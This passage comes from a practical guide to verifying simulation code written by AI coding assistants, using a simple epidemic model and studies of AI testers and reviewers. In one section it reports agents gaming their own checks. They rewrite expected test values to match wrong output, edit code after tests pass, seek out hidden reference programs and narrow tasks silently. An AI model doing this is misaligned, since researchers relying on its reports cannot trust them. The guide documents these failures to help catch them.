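| 1 day | 81.2% | 78.4% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| ½ day | 80.4% | 79.0% | 80.1% | about 4% |
| ¼ day | 80.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% | about 0.2% |

The last program gives correct results with one-day steps, because failing to multiply the recovery rate by the step length makes no difference when that length is 1. With half-day steps, people recover twice as fast as they should and the epidemic collapses. A researcher who only used one-day steps would not see the error.

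The correct program approaches the exact answer from above. Allowing for the one person infected at the start, that answer is 79.72%, and the errors are 1.47, 0.71 and 0.35 percentage points. Specialists summarise this pattern as the observed order of convergence. When each step is half the previous one, it is

order = log₂(error with the longer step / error with the shorter step)

The order of accuracy here is about 1, as it should be for this method. Oberkampf and Trucano call this the key feature to determine when verifying a program, because it shows both whether the program approaches the correct solution and whether it does so as fast as the theory predicts. But an order that is too low does not prove there is a bug. They list nine possible causes, only one of which is a programming error. The others include sharp jumps in the solution and steps that are still too long.

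The leaking program also approaches 79.7%, from below. It loses about 36 people with one-day steps, 19 with half-day steps and 10 with quarter-day steps. Because this loss shrinks along with the ordinary step error, the program passes the refinement test, and only the total number of people shows that something is wrong. In *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan (2020) put a first-order coding error into a first-order method, and the standard convergence test likewise missed it. To catch it, they had to calculate how large the step error should be, as well as how fast it should shrink.

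### How much disagreement to allow

If the rules fix a value exactly, as they do for the epidemic's total, the only acceptable difference is rounding.

If the reference answer comes from the continuous equations, the tolerance also has to allow for the error due to step length, which can be estimated from a second run with a shorter step. Going from one-day to half-day steps changes the share infected by 0.76 percentage points. Since the error of a first-order method halves when the step is halved, the one-day run should be off by about twice that change, or 1.5 points. The earlier pass range of 77–83% allows roughly twice that error in each direction.

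A much tighter test is possible if the researcher estimates where the results are heading. For a first-order method, this means doubling the result with the shorter step and subtracting the result with the longer one, a calculation known as Richardson extrapolation. The half-day and quarter-day runs give

2 × 80.07% − 80.43% = 79.71%

which is 0.01 points from the exact answer. A tolerance of 0.1 points is now reasonable. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.245 instead of 0.25. With one-day steps the program prints about 82%, which is within the pass mark, but as the steps shrink its results settle at 80.8%, more than a point too high. Step error disappears as the steps get shorter, while most defects leave a gap.

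If a simulation is random, the tolerance should be based on the spread of its results. For example, a random version of the epidemic could be run for one day with infection switched off and 100 people infected, each with a 25% chance of recovering. On average 75 remain infected, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3. The average of 100 runs has a standard deviation of only 0.43, so a tolerance of three standard deviations gives a range of 73.7 to 76.3. A program that wrongly used a 20% chance of recovery would average about 80 and fail the test, although a single run of it could easily give 76, which is within the range.

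### Comparing two runs when neither answer is known

Metamorphic testing can be used when a researcher doesn't know what either of two runs should give but does know how the results should be related. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as checking related runs of a program against each other instead of checking single outputs against a correct value. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) gives the example sin(x) = sin(π − x). Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check that a program gives the same value for 1 and π − 1. Kanewala and Chen, who introduce the method to scientists, point out that it needs no extra testing tools.

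Some useful relations for the epidemic follow directly from its rules:

- If the population and the starting counts all double, every number in the trace should double.
- If both rates are halved and the step is doubled, every row should stay the same, because the rules use only each rate multiplied by the step.
- If the infection rate rises and nothing else changes, more people should catch the disease.

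The first relation can expose a program that has the number 1,000 typed into its infection rule. The program gives correct results for 1,000 people, but in a simulation of 2,000, infection spreads twice as fast as it should and nearly everyone catches the disease. The slow program satisfies all three relations because it halves the rates in both runs.

Clark tested the 1918 influenza model with 14 relations that Pullum and Ozmen had written for it. One is that if the people who die do so sooner, there should be fewer infections, because they have less time to infect others. Clark tried each relation with 30 randomly chosen changes to the input, and the 30 tests took about a quarter of a second. Twelve of the 14 relations held every time.

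The two relations that sometimes failed were themselves flawed. Under the first, a higher risk of death should increase deaths by no more than the same factor and reduce recoveries by a corresponding amount. This held in 73% of the tests and failed whenever the risk exceeded 20%, because so many people then died before infecting others that the epidemic slowed. Under the second, deaths should start to rise later if fewer people are infected at the start. This held in 93% of the tests and failed when the starting number was reduced by 6% or less, too little to cause a noticeable delay.

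A non-specialist could easily write relations with similar flaws. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the method's lasting weakness, because testers often guess the relations and cannot be sure they are valid. It is safer to start with relations that follow from the written rules, like the first two for the epidemic.

The same relations also revealed a possible bug in Covasim, a widely used COVID-19 model that simulates individual people. Testing one relation required raising the number of people infected at the start, but Covasim stopped with an error when Clark raised it from 1,000 to more than 10,000 in a population of over 100 million. The error seemed to come from a feature that lets one simulated person represent many, and Clark reported the problem to the developers.

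Covasim's results vary by chance, so each comparison needed 30 runs before the change and 30 after. Clark estimated that the full set of tests, at 18 minutes a run, would take 315 days on one machine, and so used a much coarser population instead. A failed relation also gives little help with repairs. It shows that a program has a fault but not which part of the code contains it, as *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) notes.

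### Manufactured solutions

With a manufactured solution, the tester chooses an answer first and then works out which problem has that answer. For example, the tester might choose an epidemic in which the number of susceptible people is always 500 and the number of infected starts at 100 and rises by exactly 10 a day. The epidemic's rules alone would not produce these numbers, so the tester has to add people arriving from outside.

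With 500 people susceptible and N fixed at 1,000, there are 0.5 × I × 500 / 1,000 new infections a day, or 0.25 × I. This equals the number of recoveries, so I would stay level without arrivals. To make it rise by 10 a day, 10 infected people must arrive each day. S would lose 25 people on the first day, 27.5 on the second and 30 on the third, so the same numbers of susceptible people must arrive to keep it at 500. The researcher gives the assistant these arrivals and asks it to add them at the end of each day.

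The program should then print S = 500 every day, and I = 100, 110, 120 and so on. Because the chosen answer rises in a straight line, the step length causes no error, and the numbers should match almost to the last digit. The three faulty programs from earlier examples all fail on the first day. The leaking program gives I = 108.75, the slow one gives S = 512.5, and the one with a recovery rate of 0.2 gives I = 115.

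Specialists usually choose curved answers that use every term in the equations, then test whether the error shrinks at the right rate. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) tests a plasma simulation program this way, and describes the method as suitable for general situations where no formula for the solution exists. Oberkampf and Trucano rank manufactured solutions above all other reference answers, partly because many textbook solutions involve infinite series or integrals that a computer can only approximate.

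The main disadvantage is the work involved. For equations in space and time, the tester has to differentiate the chosen answer, usually with algebra software, and insert the resulting terms into the code. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* says the procedure takes some creativity and skill, and a report by the US National Academies adds that it becomes harder as models get more complex. Someone who has not read the code also has to trust the assistant to add the new terms without changing anything else. A non-specialist could manage the epidemic example but would need an expert for most research simulations.

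### Published benchmark problems

A benchmark problem comes with a full description and an accepted answer. *Code verification*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, advises people using a new method to "test, test and test again" with simple benchmarks that isolate the feature they need. Oberkampf and Trucano report that NAFEMS had published roughly 30 verification problems by 2007, mostly in solid mechanics. They also warn that results on these problems probably depend on the user's skill.

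Benchmarks can catch errors that general checks miss. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering code, one agent's program passed the general consistency tests the agent had written but failed all six of the study's benchmark checks.

A coding assistant may have seen a well-known benchmark and its answer in training, so it is sensible to change one of the benchmark's input numbers if the formula for the answer allows it. Another program's output is a weaker reference than a formula. Oberkampf and Trucano say comparisons between programs have limited value unless someone has shown that the reference program's result is highly accurate, and mention published "benchmark solutions" that other researchers later found lacking.

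### Which test catches which defect

The table shows the results of seven tests on five faulty versions of the epidemic program. All the tests except the refinement test use one-day steps. The doubling-time test accepts values within 10% of 3.1 days. As before, the share infected includes everyone who is no longer susceptible.

| Defect | Recovery only | Infection only | Total stays 1,000 | Share is 77–83% | Refinement settles at 79.7% | Doubling time | Doubled population |
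|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S updated too early (leaking) | pass | FAIL | FAIL | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Both rates halved (slow) | FAIL | FAIL | pass | pass | pass | FAIL | pass |
| Recovery rate 0.2 instead of 0.25 | FAIL | pass | pass | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | pass |
| Step length missing from recoveries | pass | pass | pass | pass | FAIL | pass | pass |
| Population of 1,000 typed into the code | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | FAIL |

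No single test catches every defect, and each of the last two is caught by only one. Neither of those two affects the original run, whose result is correct, so no check of that run could find them. They start to affect results when someone reuses the program with a different step or population.

As the steps shrink, the program with a recovery rate of 0.2 converges smoothly, but to about 89% instead of the exact answer. A researcher who did not know the exact answer might accept the result because it appears to pass the refinement test. The one-day tests with a single process are the most useful for the effort here, because they catch the first three defects with a minute of arithmetic.

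### A program that applies the checks

Non-specialists may not know which of these tests their problem needs. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Chengshuai Yang, March 2026) describes a system that automates many of the standard ones. A language model turns a request into a structured specification, the Judge examines the specification, and a language model then writes and runs the simulation.

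The Judge makes five checks before anything runs:

1. The units agree throughout the equations.
2. The boundary and starting conditions are complete and compatible.
3. The problem has a single, stable solution, and the numerical method will converge to it.
4. The specification describes the right type of problem.
5. The computer can afford steps small enough for the accuracy required.

If a check fails, the system redesigns the simulation, up to three times, or rejects the request and gives a reason. After the run, the Judge checks the result for conserved totals, symmetry, physical limits such as non-negative values, and whether quantities that should only rise or only fall do so. It also substitutes the solution back into the equations to see how closely it satisfies them.

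One test involved reconstructing images from a CT scanner. Without the Judge, the program assumed that the measurements covered a full turn instead of half a turn. The resulting image had doubled edges and more than 5,000 negative values, which are physically impossible.

Of Yang's 134 cases, 56 (42%) failed silently without the Judge. The five checks before the run reduced this to 8 (6%), and the audit afterwards reduced it to 2 (1.5%). These percentages do not show how often ordinary requests fail, because the 134 cases include 12 problems that Yang had used to design the checks and 50 inputs written to cause trouble.

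The other 72 cases are better evidence. Twelve scientists from different institutions each submitted six problems they had already solved in their own research. A coordinator with no ties to Yang's company collected them, and Yang set the criteria for success before running any of them.

| Tasks | Solved with the Judge | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems (18) | 18 | 14 |
| Standard research problems (30) | 27 | 17 |
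| Problems at the research frontier (24) | 19 | 7 |
| All (72) | 64 (89%) | 38 (53%) |

Only one of the eight unsolved tasks ended in a wrong answer. The Judge correctly rejected three because they had no well-defined solution, and rejected two more because the request was ambiguous. The other two ran out of memory. The third check mattered most, since removing it reduced the number of solved tasks from 64 to 50.

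There are several reasons for caution. Yang is the sole author and founded the company that develops the system, a conflict of interest that the paper acknowledges. The main text and the supplement name different language models as the one used. The count of two remaining failures is doubtful, because the list of troublesome inputs includes three that the audit missed. The error limits the system reports are valid only if the specification is right. When Yang submitted 20 vague or incomplete requests, the language model wrote the wrong equations for four of them. The paper reports in one passage that the Judge caught all four, but gives its catch rate as 75% in another.

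The Judge also cannot check whether correct equations describe the real world. Yang's system simulated COVID-19 in eight US counties, and every simulation passed the checks on population, negative values and deaths. But their peak timing was off by 7–22%, against a target of 10%, mainly because the model could not represent when public health measures began.

Both failures Yang counts occurred near a point where a small change in the inputs changes the type of solution. In a buckling problem, the program found the symmetrical solution, and in a flow near a critical speed, it found the wrong one of several possible patterns. Both wrong solutions still satisfied the equations, so they passed the checks.

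Yang suggests changing the inputs by about 5%, running the simulation again and flagging the result if it changes by more than half. Nobody has yet tested how well this check works, but it needs no expertise. For the epidemic, increasing the infection rate from 0.5 to 0.525 raises the exact share infected only from 79.7% to 82.2%. If the infection rate equals the recovery rate of 0.25, the same 5% increase raises the share from about 4% to 11%, which is enough to be flagged.

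## Letting the model, or a second model, do the checking

Somebody has to choose each test in the previous section and work out the right answer. That job could also go to a language model, whether the one that wrote the program, a fresh copy of it in a new conversation, or a model from another company. A check is more useful the less it shares with whatever caused the error, and these three options differ greatly in how much they share.

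### Asking the assistant whether its code is right

Asking the assistant whether it is sure is the easiest check, but it is almost never independent, because the conversation already contains the assistant's reading of the request, its code and its explanation. If it halved both rates in the epidemic simulation because it misunderstood the step length, it will probably approve the halved rates when asked. In the graphene project, Claude kept defending a growth rate that was 200 times too fast.

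Asking a model for criticism works better than asking it for reassurance, but somebody still has to act on the criticism. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two projects in which agents had AI tools review their papers. The reviews identified many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing them. The news site Inc. Russia reports a similar pattern in *Into the Unknown*, where the most common faults included weak self-checking and writing a problem down instead of solving it. In 21 cases, an agent narrowed the task without saying so.

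A "yes" from the assistant is therefore very weak evidence that the program is correct. It can be useful to have the assistant list the places where the program is most likely to be wrong, as long as the researcher then tests them.

### Asking it to write tests

A test is better evidence than a model's opinion of the code because the program has to produce a number. But if the assistant writes the test, it also chooses the settings, the expected value and the tolerance.

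*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Erfan Hamdi, Joel Shor and Emma Lejeune, November 2026) measures how well models write such tests. It uses 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into small cells to calculate how it stretches, bends or vibrates. Fifteen models attempted each task five times from a detailed specification, without being able to run their code. The researchers ran each program on fixed inputs and compared its output with a correct program's.

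The same models also wrote tests for these tasks. A test succeeded only if it accepted the correct program and rejected every faulty program the researchers prepared for it. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
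| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 32.9% |

Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but only about half of its tests succeeded. On two versions of a task about bending a thin plate, it wrote a correct program in all ten attempts, but none of its tests met the standard. GPT-5.6 Luna was much better at testing than at programming. A researcher cannot assume that the model that writes the best programs also writes the best tests.

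The test scores depend on which faulty programs the researchers prepared. The models also wrote each test from a supplied description of what it should examine, so the scores do not directly measure how well an agent checks its own work.

### One success in three, or three in three

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune also tested six of the models as agents, which could run and revise their code before submitting it. They used two set-ups, a minimal one of their own called SimpleAgent and a general coding agent called OpenHands. They report two measures of success that are easy to confuse. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass³ is the chance that all three are.

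Suppose a model solves a task in three of five attempts. There are ten possible sets of three attempts. Only two of the five programs are wrong, so every set includes at least one correct program and the estimated Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten sets has three correct programs, so the estimated Pass³ is 10%.

Pass@3 matters to someone who can recognise a correct program, because they can ask for three and keep the one that passes a good test. Pass³ better fits a researcher who uses whatever the assistant delivers. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a Pass@3 of 96.5% but a Pass³ of 77.1%. No model exceeded a Pass³ of 78.8% in either set-up. For GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left Pass³ at about 38%, so Luna solved more tasks occasionally but did not become more dependable.

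Asking the same model again is less useful than it sounds, because it tends to fail on the same tasks. If Fable 5.1's failures had been spread at random, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded 99.8% of the time, but the actual figure was 93.5%. All 11 failures were on four tasks, and five were on the hardest version of the plate problem, which the model never solved.

### How agents pass their own tests and still get it wrong

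The agents finished 926 programs, and 249 were wrong. The agent had checked its work in some way before submitting each of those 249. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune sorted the failures of self-verification into six kinds. A run could show more than one kind, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for the motion of elastic solids only on a perfect cube. The program failed when the cells were distorted. |
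| Checks are too general | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 accepted a program for the same task because some of its matrices were symmetrical and objects could move without deforming. It also failed on distorted cells. |
| Tests share the program's error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the misreading in both the program and the expected results. |
| The agent changes the test to fit the program | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
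| The agent changes the program after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna edited the rule for permanent deformation after its tests had passed. The running total of deformation then came out negative, which is impossible. |
| Tests are too loose | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always printed zero would have passed. |

The two most common failures occurred together in 137 runs. In the epidemic example, an agent would commit both if it ran the program once at the standard settings and declared it correct after confirming that nobody disappeared and no count was negative, two checks that the slow program would pass.

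The third kind is the hardest for a researcher to notice because the test looks rigorous. If the assistant uses the wrong recovery rate, 0.125 a day, it will calculate that 87.5 of 100 infected people are still infected after one day. The slow program prints exactly 87.5, and the assistant reports agreement to many decimal places. The researcher can see the problem only by checking the expected value against the specification, which takes one multiplication.

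Loose tests are also easy to write by accident. On day 1 of the epidemic, the number of infected should rise from 1 to 1.2495. A test with a tolerance of half a person, which seems strict in a population of 1,000, would pass a program in which the number stays at 1.

Language models assigned the labels, so some may be wrong. Three models gave identical labels in 104 of the 249 cases, and GPT-6 Astra settled the other 145. The analysis covers only failed runs. Agents may have used equally thin tests in many successful runs, so the percentages do not show how much a thin test raises the risk of failure.

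### Asking for a second program

Researchers can check a program without knowing the right answer by comparing its output with that of a second program written from the same specification. Engineers tried this long before language models and called it N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. If two versions each failed on one input in a thousand, and their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million.

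In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes their experiment, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program, the Launch Interceptor Program, without communicating. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of fault explained most of the shared failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such failures to programmers reading an ambiguous specification the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning similarly.

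Separately written programs can still expose errors when they disagree. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data. The packages implemented the same or similar published algorithms and ran on the same data with the same settings. Their disagreement, which a user with only one package could not have seen, grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

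Companies train language models on much of the same public text and code, so the models have more in common than programmers at two universities do. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven older models complete code at points where programmers had previously made mistakes. Of the bugs the models produced, 44% were identical to the programmers' original bugs. Two models that learned the same mistake from the same source can both repeat it.

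Studies of other kinds of question also find that models tend to be wrong together:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of these questions, although neither company has described any link between the two. More accurate models tended to share more errors.
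- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

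None of these studies concerns simulation code. A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two faulty programs are less likely to give the same wrong result. But the finite element tasks show that models struggle with the same scientific problems. On one task, about the formulas for a triangular plate element, only 4 of the 75 attempts by the 15 models succeeded.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of correctness when they tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each model writes a correct program for 60 of 100 requests. If their failures are independent, both are correct for 36 requests and both are wrong for 16. If one of those 16 pairs gives the same wrong result, 36 of the 37 agreements are correct, or 97%. Suppose instead that their failures overlap more, so that both are correct for 52 requests and both are wrong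 for 32. If half of those 32 pairs give the same wrong result, only 52 of 68 agreements are correct, or 76%. Agreement still raises confidence above the 60% for one model alone, but by much less.

Disagreement is stronger evidence, because if two programs should give identical results and do not, at least one of them is wrong. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) compared programs that a model had written for the same task and used the disagreement to set a lower limit on its error rate. At least one of the two programs in each disagreeing pair is wrong, so if 40% of pairs disagree on a given input, at least 20% of the programs must be wrong on that input.

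This method identified about two-thirds of the incorrect programs, and for the average task it raised no false alarms. Comparing outputs cannot reveal an error that every version makes, so a second program will probably catch many mistakes but not misreadings that all the models tend to make.

Comparing simulations takes more care than comparing ordinary programs, because two correct simulations can give different results if they use different step sizes. Either the specification must fix the method and step size, or the researcher must refine the steps in both programs before comparing them. Comparing the traces is also better than comparing the final numbers, since the slow program's final share could be mistaken for a difference in method.

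If the two programs don't have to use the same method, using different ones makes their errors more independent. One assistant could write the daily rules directly, while another uses an established solver for the differential equations. Both could still misread the recovery rate, but they are unlikely to both update S too early. When the results differ, the researcher should work out the first differing value by hand rather than ask for a third program to break the tie, since the two programs that agree may share an error.

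### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read the code, or the report that describes the results, and list the errors it finds, instead of writing another program. Recall and precision measure how good such a reviewer is. Recall is the share of the real errors that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. A reviewer that called every line wrong would have 100% recall but very low precision.

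AI reviewers have quickly become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often they find errors planted in economics papers that evaluate government policies. The first reasoning models found roughly 30% of them. By February 2026, about 18 months later, the best models found five in six, and in July a version of OpenAI's Codex found 99% in papers with a single planted error. Reviewers found a smaller share when a paper contained several errors, and their confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a person could skip the check.

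Results are similar for medical papers. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors planted in three clinical trial reports, and up to 99% in a further test on 58 newer reports. In 2008, human reviewers found 27% of the errors in the first three reports, but nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first serious one.

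High recall on planted errors shows that a model can find known errors, but not how many false alarms it raises. A recent audit of astrophysics papers shows that there can be many. Its organisers used Claude Opus 5.5 and announced 872 major errors from close checks of 659 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of these are the AI's own mistakes, and that human experts could spot them quickly. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined several claims about papers he knew. The first on the list objected to how one paper had compared its simulations with observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and there was no error. He checked too few claims to estimate the audit's precision.

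When most of the code is correct, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. Suppose 4 of a program's 200 functions contain an error. A reviewer finds all 4 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 196, which is about 10. Recall is 100%, but precision is only 4 out of 14, or 29%. Someone who reads code could dismiss the false alarms in an afternoon, but someone who doesn't might ask the assistant to "fix" all 14 and so damage 10 correct functions. Agents in the HelixForge project damaged correct code in this way after a faulty audit wrongly flagged it.

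The choice of model and the ability to run code both make a big difference to how many errors are found. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers from astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, with the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With long, detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors by reading alone. It found 91.1% when it worked as an agent that could write and run its own checks, and its rate for mathematical errors rose from 55.0% to 71.4%. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10% on papers without planted errors, and the false alarms came mainly from complaints about mathematics.

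Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports the same advantage in a study of 936 research agents, where reviews that ran the code and data caught flaws that text-only reviews missed.

Researchers can also use a ready-made code reviewer. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, summarises a World Bank audit of 110 published papers in economics and political science. Although 85% were computationally reproducible, 26 papers had substantive coding errors. The World Bank team has since released more than 60 checks for an AI agent, which reads the code without changing it and ranks its findings by severity.

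A researcher who can't judge the findings should ask for a demonstration of each one: settings that make the program print a wrong value, the right value, and how to calculate it. For the leaking epidemic program, this would be the infection-only run with its hand-calculated counts. A finding without a demonstration may still be correct, but someone who reads code should look at it before the assistant changes anything.

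### A second model as tester

A tester needs the specification and the running program, but not the code. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune tried this approach after seeing how often agents' own tests failed. They paired Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. One model wrote the program and the other tested it, and then the two swapped roles.

The coder and the tester had separate conversations, and both received the specification. The coder could run its own program at most three times before handing over a version. The tester received a compiled copy, which it could run without seeing the source code. It worked out tests from the specification, ran them, and sent the coder written feedback that named the failed tests but did not include the test files. The tests carried over to the next version unless the tester rewrote or withdrew them. Only the tester could approve the final program.

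In one run, Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material. Its first version matched an exact solution for an evenly stretched block to about ten decimal places, which many people would accept as proof. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved every point on the object's edge sideways by the same amount. Everything inside should have moved by that amount too, but one interior point did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then and the researchers' own evaluation.

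Like a perfect cube, an even stretch is a poor test of this program because several errors have no effect when every cell deforms the same way.

The table compares the pairs with each model working alone in a single attempt, without running any code.

| Set-up | Failures out of 85 | At least one success in three | Three in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 11 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
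| Astra codes, Fable tests | 6 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 10 | 91.8% | 84.7% |

With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, all three attempts succeeded 88.8% of the time, the highest rate in the study. This pairing cost $65.72 for 85 programs, or about 77 cents each.

The result is encouraging, but it does not yet prove that the separation caused the improvement. The study did not run either model alone as an agent, so part of the gain may come from being able to run the code. The gain was also uneven, since adding a tester cut Astra's failures from 15 to 6 but Fable's only from 11 to 10. The study did not include a tester that could read the source either, so it is unknown how much hiding the source helped. There is still good reason to hide it, because a tester that has read the program may take its expected values from the program's own logic, and the test would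 then repeat any error in that logic.

The testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. The better pair's six failures were all on two tasks, four of them on the triangular plate element that nearly every model had failed. In the earlier test-writing exercise, both models had scored 100% on that task because their tests rejected every faulty program the researchers had prepared. The pair's own programs evidently had faults that Fable's tests did not cover.

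A separate tester also cannot correct errors in the specification. If the researcher writes a recovery rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.25, the coder and the tester will both use 0.2, and the tests will not reveal that the simulated epidemic is wrong.

### Instructions for an independent tester

A researcher can copy most of this arrangement with two chat windows and no special software. The second window should hold a model from a different company if possible, and the choice should depend on how well it tests. These rules follow from the failures above:

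1. Give the tester the specification and nothing from the coder: no code, explanation, plots or earlier results.
2. Ask for the expected values before the program runs, with the working shown.
3. Ask for settings that differ from the standard run, such as another step length, population or set of starting counts.
4. Ask for a tolerance with a reason, and check that it is much smaller than the change the test measures.
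5. Keep the tests away from the coder. In early trials of the finite element study, agents went looking for the reference programs.
6. If a test fails, work out the expected value by hand before either model changes anything.
7. Run every test again on the final version of the program, even after a small edit.

For the epidemic, the request to the tester could read:

> The page below describes a simulation. You will not see the program. Write eight tests for it. For each one, give the settings, the values a correct program should print, your working, the largest acceptable difference and the reason for it, and one programming mistake that the test would catch. At least four tests must use a different step length, population, rate or starting count from those on the page. No more than two may check only totals, signs or the shape of a curve. If any sentence on the page has two possible meanings,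 list both and do not choose between them.

The last instruction is there because an ambiguous sentence in the specification is the most likely reason for two models to make the same mistake. A question from the tester, such as whether infections use the counts from the start of the day, reveals a gap that both models might have filled wrongly.

The researcher then runs the program with the tester's settings and compares the numbers. Doing this by hand keeps the two models completely apart. An agent can do it faster, but if it has access to the folder, it can also open the source code, so it should receive a compiled copy, as in the study.

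The tests are also worth testing, as Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune did with their faulty programs. The easiest way is to change the recovery rate in the program's settings to 0.2, leave the specification alone and run all the tests that rely on the standard rate. At least one should fail. For a harder trial, the coder can make copies of the program with one deliberate fault each, such as updating S too early, leaving the step length out of the recoveries or typing in a population of 1,000. If a set of eight tests misses one of these faults, it needs another test, and the fault shows which settings that test should use.

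## Errors that output checks miss, and when the code must be read

A passed test shows that the program gave an acceptable result in that run. It is evidence about other runs to the extent that they use the same code. The epidemic program applies the same three rules every day, so a correct day 1 is good evidence about day 40. But it is no evidence about a branch, which is code that runs only under some condition, if day 1 doesn't meet that condition (for example, "if the day is 15 or later").

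Passing a handful of tests establishes little about whether a program is correct. Suppose a program is wrong in a share p of the runs a researcher will make with it. If the researcher picks n of those runs at random and knows the right answer to each, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that is wrong in 31% of runs still has a 5% chance of passing eight tests. A program that is wrong in 1% of runs has the same chance of passing about 300. Real tests are usually less representative than random ones, because people test the settings for which they can work out the answer, and those tend to be simple.

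### What escapes

Some code never runs during the tests, so it remains untested however many tests pass. A coverage tool can find this code by recording which lines run. A researcher can ask the assistant for a coverage report without understanding the lines it lists.

Other code runs only in rare circumstances. Suppose the epidemic program has a branch that slows recovery when more than 200 people are infected at once, to represent full hospitals. At the standard settings, infections peak at 163 and the branch never runs, but it runs when the infection rate is 0.6 a day.

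Rounding can also stop a branch from running. Suppose a rule should start when the clock equals exactly 15, and the program keeps time by adding up its steps. With steps of one day, half a day or a quarter of a day, the clock reaches 15 exactly, so a refinement test that starts at one day and halves the step twice would pass. But the usual number format can't store 0.1 exactly, so after 150 steps of a tenth of a day the clock reads about 14.99999999999996. The next reading is about 15.1, and the rule never starts.

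Some defects have too small an effect to notice at the size of the test. For example, a version of the epidemic that simulates individual people might always skip the last person in a group, who then never catches the disease. In one group of 1,000, this lowers the final share by only about 0.13 percentage points. If someone later splits the population into households of four and uses the same code for each, a quarter of the population becomes immune. Other defects appear only with large inputs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, and that ordinary tests had missed for years.

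Finally, a program can correctly follow an instruction that isn't what the researcher meant. Suppose the researcher wants to cut the infection rate to 0.2 from day 15, but writes "by 0.2". The program lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.3, and about 38% of people catch the disease instead of about 12%. Tests written from the same instruction contain the same error, so they pass. Reading the code doesn't help much either, because the code matches the instruction, and only someone who knows what the researcher meant can find the error.

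### A rule that never takes effect

Now suppose the specification is right, and says that the infection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 a day from day 15 because people meet less often. The assistant adds this measure and delivers the following program:

```python
rate = 0.5
recovery = 0.25
S, I, R = 999.0, 1.0, 0.0
for day in range(200):
    if day >= 15:
        new_rate = 0.2
    infections = rate * S * I / 1000
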